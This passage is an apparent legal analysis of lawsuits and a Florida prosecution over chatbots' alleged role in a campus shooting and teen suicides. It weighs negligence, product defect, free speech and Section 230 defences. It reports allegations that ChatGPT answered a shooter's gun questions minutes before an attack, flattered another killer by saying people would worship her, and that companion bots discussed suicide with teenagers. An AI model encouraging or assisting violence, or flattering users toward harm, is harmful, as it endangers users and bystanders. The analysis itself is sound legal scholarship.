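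Negligence claims are weakest at showing that the attack would not have happened without the chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 angry users each have a 30% chance of attacking someone, and that a carelessly designed chatbot raises this to 50%. There would be about 50 attacks instead of 30, so the chatbot would have caused about 20 of the 50. For any one victim, the probability that the chatbot caused the attack would be 40%, which is less likely than not, so every victim could lose in court even though the company had caused about 20 attacks.

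If the evidence were purely statistical, a victim would win only if the chatbot had more than doubled the risk. A chat log can be much better evidence, for example if it shows a user dropping his plan and taking it up again after an encouraging reply. Without an exchange like that, a jury has to guess what the user would have done without the chatbot.

### Whether ChatGPT is a defective product

Strict product liability can avoid some of these problems, because a victim does not have to prove that the company was careless. She must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Florida lets bystanders make such claims, which matters because the shooting victims are suing over someone else's use of ChatGPT.

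OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, Law360 reported. An American case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), gives this argument some support. Two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. But it distinguished the encyclopedia from pilots' navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products because they work more like a technical tool.

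ChatGPT resembles both a book and a tool. An answer about how newspapers cover shootings is much like a page in a book. But a program that remembers some of a user's disclosures, ignores others, and is built to offer more help after almost every answer is closer to a tool with design features that engineers can test and change. Victims therefore have an incentive to blame ChatGPT's design, while OpenAI prefers to focus on the words it produced.

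Courts usually judge a design by asking whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, whether its risks outweighed its benefits, or both. A safer alternative is strong evidence of a defect. In the *DelusionEval* tests, for example, GPT-5.4 discouraged violence much more often than GPT-4o. But American federal courts do not normally let victims use a later improvement to prove that the older version was defective, though they may use it to prove that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this. GPT-5.4 came out after the Florida shooting, so the victims would need evidence that OpenAI could have built something similar by April 2025.

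The defect must also have caused the injury. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT was sycophantic, but many of the answers Ikner received on the day of the shooting were plain facts, which a less flattering chatbot might also have given. The better argument is that ChatGPT lacked a safeguard to connect his questions about shootings with his questions about guns. Joshi would still have to show that a refusal to answer would have changed what he did.

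### Failure to warn users

Product makers must also warn people about dangers they know or should know about. This is separate from any duty to warn the police. A victim must prove that the warning was missing or inadequate and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

The last requirement is very hard to meet in a case like Ikner's. A notice that ChatGPT tends to agree with its users would be very unlikely to have stopped a man who was preparing to shoot strangers. His victims were the people who would have benefited from a warning, but most of them could not have acted on it.

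The claim fits the deaths of teenagers much better. Sewell Setzer's mother or Adam Raine's parents might have looked at their son's phone, or taken the app away, if the company had told them plainly that a child could become attached to a chatbot and talk to it about suicide. A parent's evidence about what she would have done may be coloured by hindsight, but a jury could easily believe it.

### Aiding and abetting in a civil suit

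A person who knowingly gives substantial help to someone else's wrongdoing can also have to pay damages. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user, and the relatives had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack.

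ChatGPT's help was more specific than that, since it wrote new answers to one man's questions. But it wrote them automatically, under the same rules as for everyone else, and OpenAI can compare this with the social networks' automatic video recommendations. A company that had read a user's threats and left the account open would have a much weaker defence.

Causation is easier to establish for aiding and abetting than for negligence, because help can be substantial even if the attacker could have managed without it. It is hardest to establish when the help was trivial, such as telling a student when a building is busy. The usual obstacle is proving what the company knew, which may be why Joshi's claims against OpenAI, as News4JAX lists them, do not include aiding and abetting.

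### Free speech and the test for incitement

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits civil suits as well as prosecutions, because a court that awards damages for speech uses the state's power to penalise it. Joshi has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The first dispute is about whether a chatbot's output is speech. No human chose the sentences, and software that picks likely words has no opinion to express, but readers also have rights. If Florida banned chatbots from discussing abortion, most people would call it censorship, regardless of who or what wrote the text. So it seems right to give a chatbot's output some protection. Companies could still be liable, since people can be liable for fraud, threats and negligent professional advice, all of which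 consist of words.

If the output is protected speech, the victims have to meet the test set in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). The Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that a state can't punish someone for advocating violence unless the words are intended to produce "imminent lawless action" and are likely to do so. In a later case, the Court protected a protester who shouted about taking the street "later", because the words were at most a call for action at some indefinite time.

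The Brandenburg test suits a speaker in front of a crowd but produces odd results for a chatbot. Ikner received his last answer three minutes before the first shots, so the violence was imminent, but the answer explained something about a gun and didn't advocate anything. ChatGPT allegedly told the Tumbler Ridge killer that people would worship her, which is much closer to advocacy, but about five months before she attacked anyone. A chatbot may gradually influence someone who confides in it every night without sending any single urgent message, and the test doesn't account for slow persuasion. It also requires intent, which again raises the question of whose intent that would be.

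### The murder-manual case

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the best precedent for avoiding *Brandenburg*. In 1993 a contract killer murdered a woman, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. He had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and followed much of its advice. The victims' relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders.

A federal appeals court allowed the suit to go ahead. It held that Brandenburg protects arguing for violence in the abstract, but not giving detailed instructions with the intent to help criminals carry them out. The publisher settled in 1999 without a trial.

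In some ways this reasoning fits a chatbot's reply better than it fit the book. *Hit Man* had thousands of buyers, and many of them were probably novelists or merely curious. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, so if that person has announced a plan to kill someone, the company can't argue that the reply also had innocent readers. The chatbot can also tailor its instructions to that person's circumstances, which a book can't do.

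But the case depended heavily on an unusual concession. To get a quick ruling on the First Amendment, the publisher accepted, for the sake of argument, that it intended the book to help murderers. OpenAI will not concede that about its chatbot, and its published rules forbid such use. The court also warned that the First Amendment might bar a claim based only on the publisher's knowledge that someone could misuse the information. Rice would therefore be most useful against a company that had deliberately built a chatbot to help with crimes, or perhaps one whose staff knew what a particular user was planning and let the chatbot keep helping.

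The case is less relevant to encouragement. If a chatbot tells the warehouse clerk that his supervisor deserves to suffer, it has given him no instructions. A lawyer who wants to avoid Brandenburg would then have to argue that privately encouraging a known would-be attacker is a way of taking part in the crime. That argument would probably succeed against a human friend who wanted the attack to happen.

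### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. So a person defamed on a social network can usually sue the author of the post but not the network. The law does not limit federal prosecutions, but it overrides inconsistent state laws, so OpenAI might use it as a defense against Florida's prosecutors as well as against victims who sue.

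The protection covers only information provided by someone else. The law defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Since ChatGPT composes its replies, OpenAI appears to be at least partly responsible for them. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar observation about AI-written text at a 2023 hearing, though a remark at a hearing has no legal force.

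A company could argue that the model learned from text by other people and that the user's prompts shaped the reply. This might work when a chatbot quotes a web page or repeats what the user has just typed. It is much less convincing when the chatbot writes a new sentence telling someone to go ahead. News4JAX reported that Joshi's lawyers had used the complaint to prepare for a Section 230 defence. If courts accepted that defence, they could dismiss many of these suits without deciding whether the replies were dangerous.

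### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first important ruling on these defences came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, allowed most of the claims to continue.

Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies had compared it with films and video games but had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as expression. She accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, so she had not ruled out a First Amendment defence later.

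She also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction is much like the one the mushroom case would draw, and it gives lawyers a good reason to concentrate on design features such as age checks. The line will be hard to draw in practice because sycophancy, for example, is a feature of the design that a jury can see only in what the chatbot says.

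At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would justify a claim, so the ruling did not establish that Character.AI caused Setzer's death. FIRE (2025), an American free-speech group, filed a brief supporting an immediate appeal on whether the First Amendment protects the output of AI systems. In September 2025 Garcia (2025) took her complaints to the US Senate, where she described chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

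Browning (2026) reports in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* that Google and Character.AI settled with her in January 2026, after facing similar suits in New York, Texas and Colorado. Because the case settled, no appeal court decided the speech question, and no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. Conway's trial-court ruling does not bind other judges, but it shows that victims can at least get past the first stage of a lawsuit by treating companion chatbots as products. Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, asks whether this approach might be an alternative to new laws.

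### The victims' suits in Florida

Victims of the Florida State University shooting have brought several suits in federal court. Joshi filed hers on 10 May 2026, claiming negligence, gross negligence, product defects, failure to warn, negligent entrustment and wrongful death. Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* and Madison Askins' *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* both name OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reese Gourley, a student who was shot, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, according to Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026). Gourley is seeking punitive damages and compensation for physical injuries.

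In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, and in October it asked for three to be dismissed. No ruling on these motions had been reported by early December 2026.

Conway's ruling suggests that at least the claims about design could survive. But OpenAI has a better argument about causation than Character.AI had, because Setzer harmed himself, whereas Joshi's husband was killed in a crime someone else committed. If the judge allows the suits to continue, the victims' lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which may matter more to OpenAI than the judge's decision.

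### Florida's own suit and the proposed law

On 1 June 2026 Florida filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman in Highlands County. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public safety.

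*Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) also relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair business practices. The state says OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable for almost any task, without disclosing in the advertisements that it can be wrong. This is probably the state's most practical claim, because the state would have to show that OpenAI misled consumers, but not that ChatGPT caused the shooting or any other death.

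So far the parties have argued about which court should hear the suit. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The complaint mentions a federal law on children's online privacy, which gave OpenAI a reason to call it a federal case. But the state had written that it was making no federal claims and was citing such laws only as standards. In September Cannon sent the case back to state court because the federal court lacked jurisdiction over state consumer claims, even if they were based on a breach of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). She did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

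On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. It would also stop ChatGPT from using first-person language and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

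Uthmeier's motion argues that OpenAI's leaders have already endorsed such limits, and that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". This is a poor legal argument, because Altman could sincerely want the government to slow every company down and still object to a Florida judge stopping only his. Much of the evidence Stan describes is about AI agents breaking into computer systems, which has little to do with what ChatGPT says to a lonely student. The request about data from children under 13 is much narrower and seems easier to grant.

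The criminal investigation has moved more slowly. The Florida Attorney General's Office said it was still open when the state sued in June. In late September, Rohrer (2026) was still writing about possible charges in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

Meanwhile, Uthmeier has proposed a law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). It would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). By proposing it, he comes close to admitting that present law may not cover OpenAI. The law could not be used against OpenAI over the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after the act.

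A chatbot can't commit a crime that requires intent, so lawmakers would have to define what makes the company guilty. If companies were guilty whenever a chatbot's answer helped a criminal, they would have to treat ordinary questions about opening hours as dangerous. Under a law that punished them for leaving a user's stated plan to kill someone unchecked, companies would know what they had to build, and a jury could decide whether they had built it without asking what a machine intended.
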